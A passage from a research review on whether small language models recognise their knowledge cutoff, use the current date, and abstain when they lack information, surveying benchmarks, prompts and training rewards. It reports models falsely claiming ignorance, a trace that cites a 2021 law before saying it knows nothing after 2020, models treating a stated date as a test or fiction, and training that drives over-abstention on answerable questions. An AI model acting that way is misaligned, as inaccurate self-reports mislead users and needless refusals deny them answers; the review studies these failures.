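At the second step, the model may be wrong about its own cutoff, an error that Pęzik and colleagues saw in several models. The developer's stated cutoff can also be misleading. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models about 2,226 dated US facts, such as monthly inflation rates and share prices. Llama 3.3 70B, which is not small, has a stated cutoff of December 2023, but its accuracy fell to chance on facts dated after mid-2021. It still claimed to know the values for dates up to early 2023. Even correct reasoning from the stated cutoff would give a model no reason to doubt its answers about 2022.

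The third step requires judging how quickly a kind of fact changes. If an office changes hands every four years on average, at a constant rate, the chance of at least one change in three years is 1 − e^(−3/4), or about 53 percent. The boiling point of water won't have changed. A model can therefore also err by treating a stable fact as possibly outdated. In one of the date-induced refusals that Zahran and colleagues found, the model's stated reason was that "the knowledge cutoff date is December 2023, and the current year is 3846", although the benchmark questions didn't depend on the date.

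A model can write all of this in its trace and still fail at the last step by giving the old answer without a warning, just as it can identify a missing premise and then assume a number.

### Vietnam's new map

*ViAdminShift*, a Vietnamese benchmark from November 2026, tests part of this inference. The 2025 reform cut the number of provinces from 63 to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 wards and communes with 3,321. The researchers asked 67 models about old addresses. When a question began with a reference to the reform, 20 of the models named the new province at least half the time, so they had evidently learned about it. Without that hint, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone for no more than 11 percent of the wards.

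The main test therefore measures whether a date makes a model use newer knowledge it already has. This skill differs from admitting ignorance, but both require the model to recognize that the date matters to the question.

To test whether the date's position matters, the researchers put it either in the system prompt ("today is" followed by the date) or at the start of the question ("as of" followed by the month and year). They asked about 80 wards whose province had merged into one with a different name, and the questions did not mention the old province. The table shows the share of answers that named only the old province.

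| Where the date appeared | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| No date | 78–100% | 78–100% |
| System prompt | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models | 70–78% for GPT-6 and Kimi-K3, 29–49% for GPT-6-Luna and Muse-Glimmer-30B |
| Start of the question | 10–86% for 7 of 8 models, 1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% for 7 of 8 models, 31% for Muse-Glimmer-30B |

Reasoning helped most when the date was in the question. In that case, turning reasoning on lowered Kimi-K3's share of outdated answers by 66 percentage points, to zero. With the date in the system prompt, the same model still gave mostly outdated answers while reasoning. This is probably because "as of December 2026" in the question specifies which period the answer should describe. When the date is in the system prompt, the model has to infer that it matters to a question about a ward, and reasoning doesn't reliably lead to that inference.

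The two dates also differed in wording, so the researchers tried each wording in the other position. With reasoning off, moving the "today is" sentence into the question reduced outdated answers in six of eight models, by 14 to 76 points. Moving the "as of" instruction into the system prompt helped only three models and made GPT-5.6-Terra worse. Both the position and the wording of the date therefore matter.

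When the system prompt included the date and the models reasoned before answering, Claude Fable 5.1 gave the new province first in 90 percent of its answers. Claude Opus 5.5 named both provinces in 96 percent of its answers, almost always with the old one first. A reader would learn of the change from Opus 5.5's answers, but a program that kept only the first name would store the old province.

Reasoning can also make a model apply a date too widely. With the date in the question, Claude Haiku 5.5 named the new province for 20 percent of the merged wards with reasoning off and 94 percent with it on. But the date lowered its accuracy on wards that had kept their names, by 2 points without reasoning and 21 points with it. The model was apparently answering as if everything had changed. A small model that uses the date, when reasoning, to conclude that it doesn't know an answer could similarly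 express doubt about facts that are still true.

Without reasoning, the models got little use from a tool that returns the current date. Five of the six never called it. GPT-6-Luna called it for 29 percent of the questions and gave the old province every time. It mostly applied the result only when it had reasoning on and an instruction to call the tool, and 29 percent of its answers were still outdated.

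The researchers planned these date comparisons after seeing their first results, and ran each condition only once. In repeated runs of a related test, overall rates varied by up to 10 percentage points. Variation of that size can't explain the difference between 0 and 70 percent, but it may explain smaller ones.

### The small models in the Vietnamese test

No model in the date comparisons is known to be small. Muse-Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, and the developers of GPT-6-Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 don't disclose theirs. The researchers tested many small models, including Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, but none appeared to know about the reform. Every local model except Muse-Glimmer named the new province at most 5 percent of the time, even when the question mentioned the reorganization.

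For these models, the right conclusion from the date is "I may not know". Results from a larger part of the benchmark suggest that they may give the old answer instead. Seven models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters answered questions about wards where both the province and the ward had changed, with reasoning off and no documents. They were right 0 to 1 percent of the time and gave the old answer 88 to 95 percent of the time. Abstentions and all other errors made up at most 12 percent of answers, although some of the questions began with a date.

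However, the format discouraged abstention, because many questions were multiple-choice and the rest asked for a short name. The benchmark also counts abstentions together with answers that the scoring program can't read, so it has no separate abstention rate.

Adding dates to documents helped these small models only slightly. When the prompt contained one passage from before the reform and one from after it, both from the same kind of source, 14 to 30 percent of the models' answers were outdated. Including each passage's date lowered this by at most 4 percentage points. The five larger models that knew about the reform gave outdated answers 0 to 5 percent of the time. Prior knowledge of the change may therefore have mattered more than the dates, although those models also differed from the small ones in size and developer.

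### Telling a model that its knowledge ended earlier

In a second line of research, the prompt gives the model a knowledge cutoff earlier than its real one. Researchers do this to test forecasting, because a model asked to predict a past event that was in its training data may only be remembering the outcome.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o that their memory ended on a particular date and to answer as if they had learned nothing later. A trial succeeded if the answer changed to what a person at that date would have said. About 82.5 percent of trials succeeded for facts the question asked about directly, such as who was president, and about 70.0 percent for the meanings of words such as "TikTok".

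It worked only 19.2 percent of the time when the later knowledge affected the answer indirectly. One question asked in what year the Tokyo Olympics took place, with the memory set to end in 2018. The expected answer is 2020, since nobody in 2018 could have foreseen the pandemic that delayed the Games to 2021. The question doesn't mention the pandemic, so the model has to infer that the answer "2021" depends on an event after 2018.

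Models trained to reason did much better on these indirect questions. With the first of two prompts, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 72.3 percent and DeepSeek-V3 on 15.2 percent. OpenAI's o3 reached 47.8 percent and GPT-4o 14.4 percent. The paper concludes that such questions depend on causal reasoning, but other differences in how the models were trained may account for some of the gap.

### Step by step, or recall first?

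*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) compared ways of prompting the same model. The simplest prompt asked for a direct answer, and a second added "Let's think step by step". Two prompts devised for the study asked for one short sentence before the answer. In self-recall, the model restates its cutoff ("My knowledge is limited to information publicly available up to December 31, 2004"). In question-recall, it names a relevant fact from before the cutoff, with its year.

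The table gives success rates for large models. The first three columns cover the indirect questions from Gao and colleagues, where the model had to choose the answer that fitted the earlier cutoff. The last column covers 900 historical events, with the cutoff set zero to nine years before each one.

| Prompt | Llama 3.3 70B, indirect | GPT-4o, indirect | gpt-oss-120b, indirect | Llama 3.3 70B, historical events |
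|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 39.0% | 50.5% | 61.6% | 72.0% |
| Step by step | 32.6% | 25.1% | 61.2% | 82.2% |
| Self-recall | 53.2% | 64.6% | 68.4% | 81.6% |
| Question-recall | 43.6% | 55.1% | 68.9% | 78.2% |
| Self-recall, then question-recall | 58.6% | 66.4% | 70.2% | 89.5% |

Step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's success on the indirect questions. Asai and colleagues suggest that it leads a model to retrieve related facts from after the cutoff. In one of their examples, the cutoff was 2005 and a model was asked when YouTube's Partner Program launched, with "never launched" as the expected answer. The model's step-by-step reasoning included YouTube's start in 2005 and the program's launch in 2007, and it answered 2007. After restating its cutoff, it chose "never launched".

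On the historical events, however, step-by-step reasoning raised Llama's success by 10 points. Those questions are directly about whether a named event ever happened, so it is useful for the model to recall the event's year and compare it with the cutoff. Reasoning seems to help when it leads the model to recall such a date, and to hurt when it leads the model to recall the forbidden answer.

This result looks like the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found for R1 and o3. A model trained to reason may write the forbidden answer in its trace and then correct it because it conflicts with the cutoff, while GPT-4o's few visible steps may lead from the memory to the answer without a check against the cutoff. Neither study tested this explanation, but it is compatible with one result in the newer study. Adding step-by-step reasoning barely changed the score of gpt-oss-120b, the only model in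 that study with its own reasoning trace.

The two studies' success rates can't be compared directly, because Gao and colleagues offered two answer options, while Asai and colleagues offered four and dropped every question that any of their models got wrong without a cutoff. On the looser measure, which counts any move away from the present-day answer, GPT-4o succeeded 14.4 percent of the time in the first study and 56.7 percent in the second with the same direct prompt.

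### Why pretending not to know is different

Success at feigning ignorance is weak evidence that a model can admit real ignorance. Feigning it requires the model to find the knowledge and suppress it, whereas admitting it requires the model to notice that the knowledge is missing.

Asai and colleagues print a response that shows the difference. The question was whether El Salvador had adopted Bitcoin as legal tender, with the cutoff at the end of 2020. The model wrote that the country's legislature had passed a Bitcoin law on June 9, 2021. It then said that it had no information about events after 2020, and answered "No". The test counts this as a success, but the model's claim to have no information was false, because it had just described a law passed in 2021.

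The expected answers also differ. For the historical events, the correct response under an early cutoff is "No", meaning that the event never occurred. If a model really had no record of the event, the same answer would be premise denial. A prompt that scores well on this test could therefore encourage responses that abstention researchers treat as failures.

Qian and colleagues tested how a pretended date affects a model's answers and its claims about what it knows. Each question listed every possible value twice, once with "I already know the outcome" and once with "I do not know the outcome", so a single choice gave both an answer and a claim about knowledge. Some prompts also began "Assume that today is" followed by a date just before the outcome became known. With that instruction, GPT-5's claims of knowing the outcome fell from 39 to 1 percent, but its accuracy hardly changed, so it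 still had the knowledge.

GPT-5's claims about what it knew were unreliable even without a pretended date. Within the period it was shown to know about, it was correct on 75 percent of the facts it said it did not know, when guessing would have given about 27 percent. Qian and colleagues also tested two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, but only with reasoning off, so the experiment can't show whether a reasoning trace would make a small model's claims about its knowledge more accurate.

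### Traces that dispute the date

In some reasoning traces, the model doubts the date it is meant to reason from. The examples come from individual users and developers who noticed something odd, so they don't show how often this happens.

Several cases involve Google's Gemini 3, a large model. In early tests by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it would not accept that the year was 2025 and accused him of trickery, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. Its training data ended in 2024, and it accepted the date once it had internet access. Another user had it edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. In the summarized trace, which the user printed in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, the model treated the text as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date".

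The blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes similar traces from 2026. In one, the model considered whether it was being tested or the system clock was wrong, then assumed that the user wanted a forecast written as if it were news. According to the post, Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer after using many tokens on the hypothetical.

In these traces, the model draws nearly the reverse of the right conclusion. It finds that its knowledge stops in 2024 and that the prompt describes 2026, and concludes that the two years may be made up. The right conclusion is that it has missed two years. The reasoning resembles premise denial, applied to the date.

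A model can also be right to doubt the date it is given. A company that tests AI agents ran gpt-5-mini, a small commercial model, in a simulated business and told it that the date was August 10, 2026. OpenAI's software had also given it the real date, September 17, 2025. In its trace, the model wrote that the dates conflicted but that it could proceed, and it planned to ask whether it should simulate a start in August 2026. In another trace from the same tests, it described the business as a simulation. A small reasoning model can therefore compare two dates and draw a sensible conclusion, at least when both are in its prompt. It is harder for a model to infer from the date that it doesn't know about recent events, because it usually has to recall its training cutoff from memory.

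### Teaching a model its own cutoff

A 2026 experiment supplied that missing date by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B, which is larger than the small models in this report. Some of the training documents stated that Qwen3's cutoff was October 2024 and explained what a cutoff is. Others taught it true facts that a model with that cutoff should not have learned, such as the winner of Canada's 2025 election.

After the training, the model declined about 5 percent of the questions on these facts when the system prompt said that it was Qwen3. It declined 2 percent when the prompt said that it was Claude, a model from another company, and none when there was no system prompt. When it was instructed to play the role of Qwen3 as well as possible, it declined 17 percent. Before the training, it had declined 36 to 56 percent of the same questions.

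Whether the model knew the fact affected its refusals far more than what it had learned about its cutoff. This is mostly good, because a model that knows an answer should give it. The remaining refusals show that a belief about the cutoff can also lead a model to claim ignorance falsely. A difference of a few points is weak evidence, because the list of facts was short and the count includes generic refusals that don't mention a date.

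The experiment didn't compare reasoning modes on the cutoff questions. In related tests on one false belief about Qwen3, the fine-tuned model began to answer as if the belief were true within 500 training steps when it answered directly, but only after more than 3,000 steps when it reasoned first. Reasoning may make a model less likely to act according to a description of itself that conflicts with its other knowledge.

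### The missing four-condition test

No published experiment seems to have measured abstention in a small model with reasoning on and off, and with and without a date in the prompt. Several studies cover part of this design.

| Study | Small models | Reasoning on and off | With and without a date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ViAdminShift*, date comparisons | None known | Yes | Yes | Outdated answers |
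| Qian and colleagues | Yes | No, off in the small models | Yes, a pretended past date | Accuracy and claims of knowing |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Yes | Yes, by a step-by-step prompt | Only without reasoning | Accuracy on questions that don't depend on the date |
| *DeclineCraft* | Yes | Yes | No | Abstention |

*DeclineCraft* comes closest to testing this for abstention, but its prompts did not tell the models that time had passed. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues removed the date when the models answered directly, and each model's accuracy stayed within the range they had found across the dates of 2024. This is expected for questions with timeless answers, and it doesn't show how the models handle questions about events after the cutoff.

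The missing test would take one switchable model, such as Qwen3-8B, and ask it the same questions under four conditions: reasoning off without a date, reasoning off with a date, reasoning on without a date, and reasoning on with a date. Qwen3's template adds no date of its own, so researchers who ran the model themselves would control whether it saw one. The result of interest is how much more the date helps when the model reasons:

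interaction = (reasoning on, date − reasoning on, no date) − (reasoning off, date − reasoning off, no date)

Here are invented correct abstention rates on questions about events after the cutoff.

| | No date | Date | Effect of the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 30% | 35% | +5 points |
| Reasoning on | 15% | 40% | +25 points |

Reasoning lowers abstention by 15 points without a date and raises it by 5 points with one, an interaction of 20 points. A study with only one of these date conditions would show only the harm or only the benefit. With 300 separate questions in each condition, the margin of error on the interaction would be about 10 points either way, so the test could detect an effect of this size. Using the same questions in all four conditions should narrow the margin.

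Besides questions about new events, the test needs facts that changed after the cutoff, facts that could have changed but didn't, and facts that can't change. With only questions about new events, a model that became more cautious about everything would do well. The date should make no difference to answers about facts that can't change. The scoring would have to count abstentions, premise denials and outdated answers separately.

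The experiment would need several control prompts. A sentence of similar length without a date would show how much of the effect comes from changing the prompt at all. A date from before the cutoff would show whether the model compares the date with its cutoff or becomes cautious whenever it sees a date. Since answers can change from one plausible date to the next, the researchers should average over several. They could also state the cutoff in half the prompts to test whether the model fails because it doesn't know when its knowledge ends.

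The reasoning traces would show where the inference fails. For each response, a judge could record whether the trace mentions the date, whether it mentions a cutoff, whether it concludes that the fact may have changed, and whether the final answer admits this. These records would distinguish a model whose traces never mention the date from one that concludes the fact may have changed but still answers "Bình Dương".

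## Can a small model be taught or prompted to reason and still admit ignorance?

A small model can be taught or prompted to do both, at least when the question itself shows that information is missing. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B abstained on 47 percent of one set of unanswerable questions. Two extra sentences in the prompt raised this to 75 percent, and ten steps of training raised it to 86 percent, with a small loss on answerable questions. It is harder to get a model to admit ignorance of facts it never learned, and few researchers have tested their methods on such facts.

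A higher correct abstention rate can come from better judgement or only from more caution. A model that declined half of all questions at random would have a correct abstention rate of 50 percent, but its over-abstention rate would also be 50 percent. A simple subtraction exposes this:

separation = correct abstention rate − over-abstention rate

A random model scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100. The measure is rough because a model that abstains very rarely or very often can't score high, even if it chooses well when to abstain.

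### Permission to abstain

The easiest method is to tell the model that it may abstain. *AbstentionOPSD* measured the effect on three Qwen3 models with reasoning on, using 744 questions about mathematics, history and science. The added instruction was to answer if the given information was enough and to abstain otherwise. The table also shows two training methods from the same paper.

| Model | Method | Correct abstention | Over-abstention | Accuracy on answerable questions |
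|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 53.5% | 0.3% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Prompt | 69.6% | 0.6% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Training on 1,120 problems | 67.1% | 0.3% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Training on one problem | 64.1% | 0.3% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 47.0% | 0.0% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Prompt | 74.8% | 0.6% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Training on 1,120 problems | 76.7% | 0.9% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Training on one problem | 86.1% | 3.2% | 87.1% |
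| Qwen3-8B | None | 47.8% | 0.0% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompt | 78.7% | 0.0% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Training on 1,120 problems | 79.0% | 0.3% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Training on one problem | 85.9% | 2.6% | 89.1% |

The prompt alone raised correct abstention by 16 to 31 points and lowered accuracy by at most about 2 points. It also cut the models' reasoning on unanswerable questions by more than half, which saved computing time.

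Telling a model it may admit ignorance helps much less when it has to judge whether it knows the answer from memory. Thakur and colleagues also told their models to say when they didn't know, but when the small Qwen3 models reasoned without documents, they abstained on only 13 to 22 percent of the unanswerable Minecraft questions.

Prompting also does little to make a model predict its own mistakes. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 large models ordinary test questions, offered them 0 points for "I don't know", and announced a penalty of 1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. On grade-school mathematics, the models typically abstained less than 1 percent of the time, whatever the penalty. These questions all had answers, so they did not test whether a model can spot a missing premise.

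Worked examples in the prompt take a little more computation, because the model has to process them every time. In *Abstain-R1*, Zhai, Liang and Kang used five examples, one of them unanswerable. The correct abstention rate of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose from 9.4 to 59.2 percent, and its over-abstention rate rose from 18.8 to 23.2 percent. Part of the gain may have come from showing the model the required format, since a refusal counted only if the model wrote "I don't know" in a box. The 7B version's correct abstention rate started at 47.2 percent and didn't improve.

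### Asking the same question twice

A model can be unsure of an answer yet never choose to abstain. In *Second Guess*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) look for this uncertainty by asking each multiple-choice question twice, the second time with "I don't know" inserted at a random place among the options. The system keeps the answer if the model picks it both times and abstains otherwise.

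The test used four instruct models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, without step-by-step reasoning, and 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. On average, 40.3 percent of the models' original answers were wrong. The reported averages imply that the method withheld half of these wrong answers and about 16 percent of the correct ones.

The models rarely chose "I don't know". On one benchmark, Qwen3-4B switched 2 of its wrong answers to that option and 21 to some other option. Offering the option without comparing the two answers lowered the error rate only from 40.3 to 38.0 percent. The method detects unstable answers. The extra option may not be necessary, because inserting it also moves the other options, and that alone might change the answers. The study's baselines don't include a second prompt that only reorders the options.

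Weak models gained the most. Llama-3.1-8B answered about 32 percent of the graduate-level questions in SuperGPQA correctly, and its combined share of wrong answers and needlessly withheld correct ones fell by more than 25 percentage points on that set. Qwen3-4B answered about 85 percent of a set of common-sense questions correctly and showed no gain on them.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal leave step-by-step reasoning to future work. Such reasoning could make a changed answer a less reliable sign of what a model knows. When Zahran and colleagues changed only the batch size, SmolLM3-3B, which reasons before answering, switched between right and wrong on 16 percent of questions.

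### Reconstructing the question from the trace

*Answering the Wrong Question* uses the reasoning trace to decide whether to abstain, in a method called Trace Inversion. The model first writes a trace and an answer. It then tries to reconstruct the question from the trace alone. If the reconstruction differs too much from the original question, the system abstains.

Suppose a model solves the pizza problem by assuming 12 slices. The reconstructed question would probably state that the pizza had 12 slices, and comparing it with the original would reveal the assumption.

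Three checks vote on whether the two questions match. One compares numerical representations of their meaning, one asks the model itself, and one uses a separate safety model to test whether the original question supports the reconstruction. The numerical check did best on mathematics, where an invented detail stands out, but missed subtler changes. For example, it missed a change that the safety model caught, in which the original question asked which of two people was not comfortable using a phone and the reconstruction asked who was more likely not to be comfortable.

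The only small model in the study was Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters. Averaged over nine datasets, Trace Inversion made the right decision 70.2 percent of the time, compared with 51.9 percent for the best of five competing methods. A decision was right if the method abstained when the model's answer would be wrong, or answered when it would be right. This score counts wrong answers given and correct answers withheld together, so it doesn't show how many correct answers the method withheld. The method also prompts the model three times for each question.

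Adding step-by-step reasoning to the five competing methods made them slightly worse, by 1.6 to 2.5 points averaged over the study's four models. Trace Inversion will probably struggle with incorrectly recalled facts, because a reasoning trace can address the user's exact question and still contain such an error.

### Ten updates on one problem

*AbstentionOPSD* trains the effect of the abstention prompt into the model's weights. The training uses a single problem, which asks for the price of a 36-minute payphone call. The rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the problem doesn't give the initial rate.

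At each of ten steps, the model writes 32 responses to this problem without the abstention prompt. The frozen copy of the model, which is given the prompt, scores every possible next token in these responses, and training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. For example, where the model is about to assume a rate, the copy may give a higher probability to ending the reasoning and abstaining. This method requires neither a correct answer nor a label marking the problem as unanswerable, whereas Judge-Then-Solve started from 1,091 examples.

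After training, Qwen3-4B abstained correctly more often than it did with the prompt. In its trace, the model identified the gap in nearly four out of five unanswerable questions before training, but it still gave an unsupported answer in 42.7 percent of those cases. After training, it did so in 4.5 percent.

Two controls show that the missing information caused the improvement. When the researchers put the initial rate back into the problem and repeated the training, the correct abstention rate was 45.8 percent, about the same as before training. Five short problems that lacked a necessary fact but contained no mathematics raised correct abstention to 76.7 percent on average.

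Qwen3-1.7B did better with the prompt than after the training, because its overall score peaked at the fourth update and then declined. With further training, the larger models increasingly over-abstained on difficult science questions, where a gap in the model's knowledge resembles a missing premise. The training also can't teach a model to catch factual errors that the prompted copy misses, and *AbstentionOPSD* suggests a stronger teacher or retrieval for those.

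### A reward for saying what is missing

An admission of ignorance is more useful if it tells the user what information to add. Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to do this in two stages. They first fine-tuned it on about 4,600 examples with reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on the competition mathematics problems from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, about 30 percent of them unanswerable.

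The reward in the second stage is the sum of two parts:

reward = format + content

The format part of the score is 1 if the model puts its reasoning and its final answer in the required places, and 0 otherwise. The content part depends on whether the question has an answer. A small checking model compares the explanation that follows "I don't know" with a reference explanation.

| Response | Content reward, answerable question | Content reward, unanswerable question |
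|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | Not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", correct explanation | Not possible | 1 |
| "I don't know", wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |

Take a model that would solve the problem half the time if it had an answer, and would correctly explain the gap 80 percent of the time if it didn't. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the problem is unanswerable. The format part is the same for either response, so only the content part matters:

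answering: 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25

abstaining: 0.5 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3) − 0.5 × 1 = −0.07

Answering is worth more than abstaining. But if the chance that the problem is unanswerable rises to 70 percent, answering is worth 0.15 and abstaining about 0.30. Abstaining becomes the better choice at about 64 percent. Without the 1-point penalty for abstaining on an answerable question, that threshold would be about 37 percent, and the model would abstain far more readily.

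Under the same formula, if the model is sure that a problem has an answer but has almost no chance of finding it, a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" earns −1. The reward therefore teaches the model to recognise flawed questions but discourages it from admitting that it can't answer a sound one.

The next table gives results on a test that Zhai and colleagues built mostly from parts of *AbstentionBench*.

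| Version of the 3B model | Correct abstention | Over-abstention | Separation | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.4% | 18.8% | −9 points | 48.8% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 23.2% | 36 points | 50.4% |
| First stage only | 51.9% | 17.3% | 35 points | 55.4% |
| Fine-tuning on more traces, no reinforcement learning | 78.4% | 24.1% | 54 points | 47.1% |
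| Trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 4 points | 67.5% |
| Both stages, no penalty for needless abstention | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46 points | 46.1% |
| Both stages, full reward | 68.1% | 20.4% | 48 points | 57.2% |

With the full reward, the 3B model abstained correctly more often than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, whose rate was 52.2 percent. It also gave a correct explanation for 55.1 percent of the unanswerable questions, up from 0.6 percent. The first stage was essential for these explanations. After reinforcement learning alone, the model abstained on 65.1 percent of the questions but gave a correct explanation for only 8.5 percent.

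Removing the penalty for needless abstention raised both warranted and needless abstention by about 15 points, leaving the gap between them nearly unchanged. The penalty therefore affects how often the model abstains but has little effect on how well it distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions. On answerable questions, the fully trained model was 8 points more accurate than the original model but 10 points less accurate than a model trained without unanswerable questions.

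The gains were smaller on Abstain-QA, a benchmark not used in training. Correct abstention rose from 30.0 to 40.1 percent, and over-abstention rose from 15.3 to 16.8 percent.

### Penalising wrong answers

Mohamadi and colleagues reward models for admitting ignorance, which Zhai and colleagues punish. In Mohamadi and colleagues' scoring, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses a fixed number of points. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only when it is more than about 91 percent likely to be right if the penalty is 10 points, or more than 50 percent if the penalty is 1.

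Researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The model has to work out from the inhabitants' statements who is a knight and who is a knave. Every puzzle has a solution, so abstaining indicates that the model has low confidence in its own reasoning.

With no penalty, the model almost never abstained, and it solved about 85 percent of the puzzles and got about 15 percent wrong. With a penalty of 1, it solved 77.5 percent and gave wrong answers to fewer than 2 percent. It abstained on about 10 percent of the easier puzzles and 60 percent of the harder ones, which is good evidence of judgement. Most of the answers it withheld would have been wrong.

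At a penalty of 20, the model abstained on every puzzle. This was a training failure, since the model trained with a penalty of 10 would have averaged 0.56 points per puzzle even when scored with a penalty of 20, while constant abstention scores zero. The penalty of 10 nearly caused the same collapse. Around step 80, that model abstained on about 90 percent of puzzles before it gradually began to answer the easier ones again. Early in training, when most attempts fail, a heavy penalty probably favors abstention so strongly that the model can stop attempting puzzles before it learns which ones it can solve.

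These models often abstained on puzzles they could solve on another attempt. Mohamadi and colleagues took the model trained with a penalty of 1 and asked it again after each abstention, up to 64 times. It solved 92.5 percent of the puzzles, and its wrong answers stayed below 8 percent. Asking again would help little with a fact the model never learned, and might only give it more chances to guess.

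### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also answer every question and warn the user through its stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to write an answer, analyse how certain it was, and state a confidence q between 0 and 1. Their reward subtracts the squared error of that confidence, as in the Brier score:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

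Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer scores −0.81 if the model states 90 percent confidence and −0.01 if it states 10 percent. Ordinary training gives the same reward whatever confidence the model states, but under this rule an answer with a 30 percent chance of being right scores an average of 0.09 when the model states 30 percent and −0.27 when it states 90 percent.

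Under the formula, the model always does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. When the stated confidence is accurate, an answer with probability p of being right earns p² on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

The training questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on two paragraphs. Damani and colleagues removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The model trained with the new reward answered 62.1 percent correctly, compared with 63.0 percent after ordinary training. They also tested whether the gain in calibration came from the reward or from the written analysis of uncertainty.

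| Reward in training | Analysis of uncertainty | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only | Yes | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Correctness and confidence | No | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Correctness and confidence | Yes | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Both helped, but the reward helped much more. Prompting an ordinary reasoning model to reflect on its uncertainty left it badly overconfident.

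To turn the stated confidence into abstention, a program would have to withhold answers below some threshold. On the six datasets other than HotpotQA, the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.50 after ordinary training, so such a filter would remove errors better than chance but would also withhold many correct answers. These datasets include SimpleQA and TriviaQA, so this method, unlike most of the others, has some evidence that it works on ordinary factual questions.

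### Questions about a particular time

Two studies trained small models on questions whose answers depend on a date. *When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a passage and a question, such as who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. The model should reply "No Answer" if the passage gives no valid answer for that period. On that question, GPT-4o named a husband she had already divorced.

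Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on one to two thousand reasoning traces from OpenAI's o1 and then applied reinforcement learning. The model's answers matched the reference exactly on 43.4 percent of the easier questions and 35.8 percent of the harder ones, compared with 40.0 and 30.0 percent for GPT-4o.

Compared with fine-tuning alone, reinforcement learning increased correct abstention on the easier questions but reduced it on the harder ones. The reward may partly explain this, since an exactly correct answer earned 2 points and a correct "No Answer" earned 1, apart from a small bonus for format. If a question has a 40 percent chance of being unanswerable, and the model has a 50 percent chance of getting it right when it is answerable, answering earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns 0.4. If both rewards were 1 point, answering would average only 0.3, and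 abstaining would be the better choice.

The share of unanswerable questions also affected how often the model abstained. In the original set of easier questions, 12.4 percent were unanswerable, and the model rarely abstained. When Zhou and colleagues raised the share to 50 percent, it abstained on every question.

What the model learned about when to abstain also did not carry over to other kinds of questions. Before training, it declined 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a reading test that does not focus on time, but it also declined 1,047 answerable ones. After reinforcement learning on the easier time-bound questions, it declined only 11 unanswerable questions and 4 answerable ones.

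Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, studied the assigned cutoffs described earlier, where a model has to answer as if it knew nothing after a given date. In their method, GPT-5.4 reads a question, a cutoff and a candidate answer, explains which facts became known only after the cutoff, and gives a verdict on the answer. The small model learns to write these critiques, but at test time it answers directly, without writing one.

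The table shows how often the models revealed an outcome that they were supposed not to know.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 76.8% | 69.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 56.0% | 62.2% |
| Checking its own answer | 29.5% | 15.2% |
| Fine-tuning on target answers | 35.5% | 20.8% |
| Fine-tuning on critiques | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The gain on these questions is very large, but it doesn't by itself show that the answers stayed useful, because a refusal or a wrong guess counts as a success. A second task, writing encyclopedia-style text from an earlier point in time, is harder to pass by saying nothing. In the 7B model's text, the share of claims that came from after the cutoff fell from 21.8 to 14.0 percent, and accuracy rose from 61.7 to 66.2 percent.

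This training teaches a model to withhold facts it has learned. Ding and colleagues left out models below 7 billion parameters because they can recall too few of the later facts to reveal them. It is still unclear whether learning to check dates would also make a small model admit that it lacks information about recent events.

### Judgement or caution?

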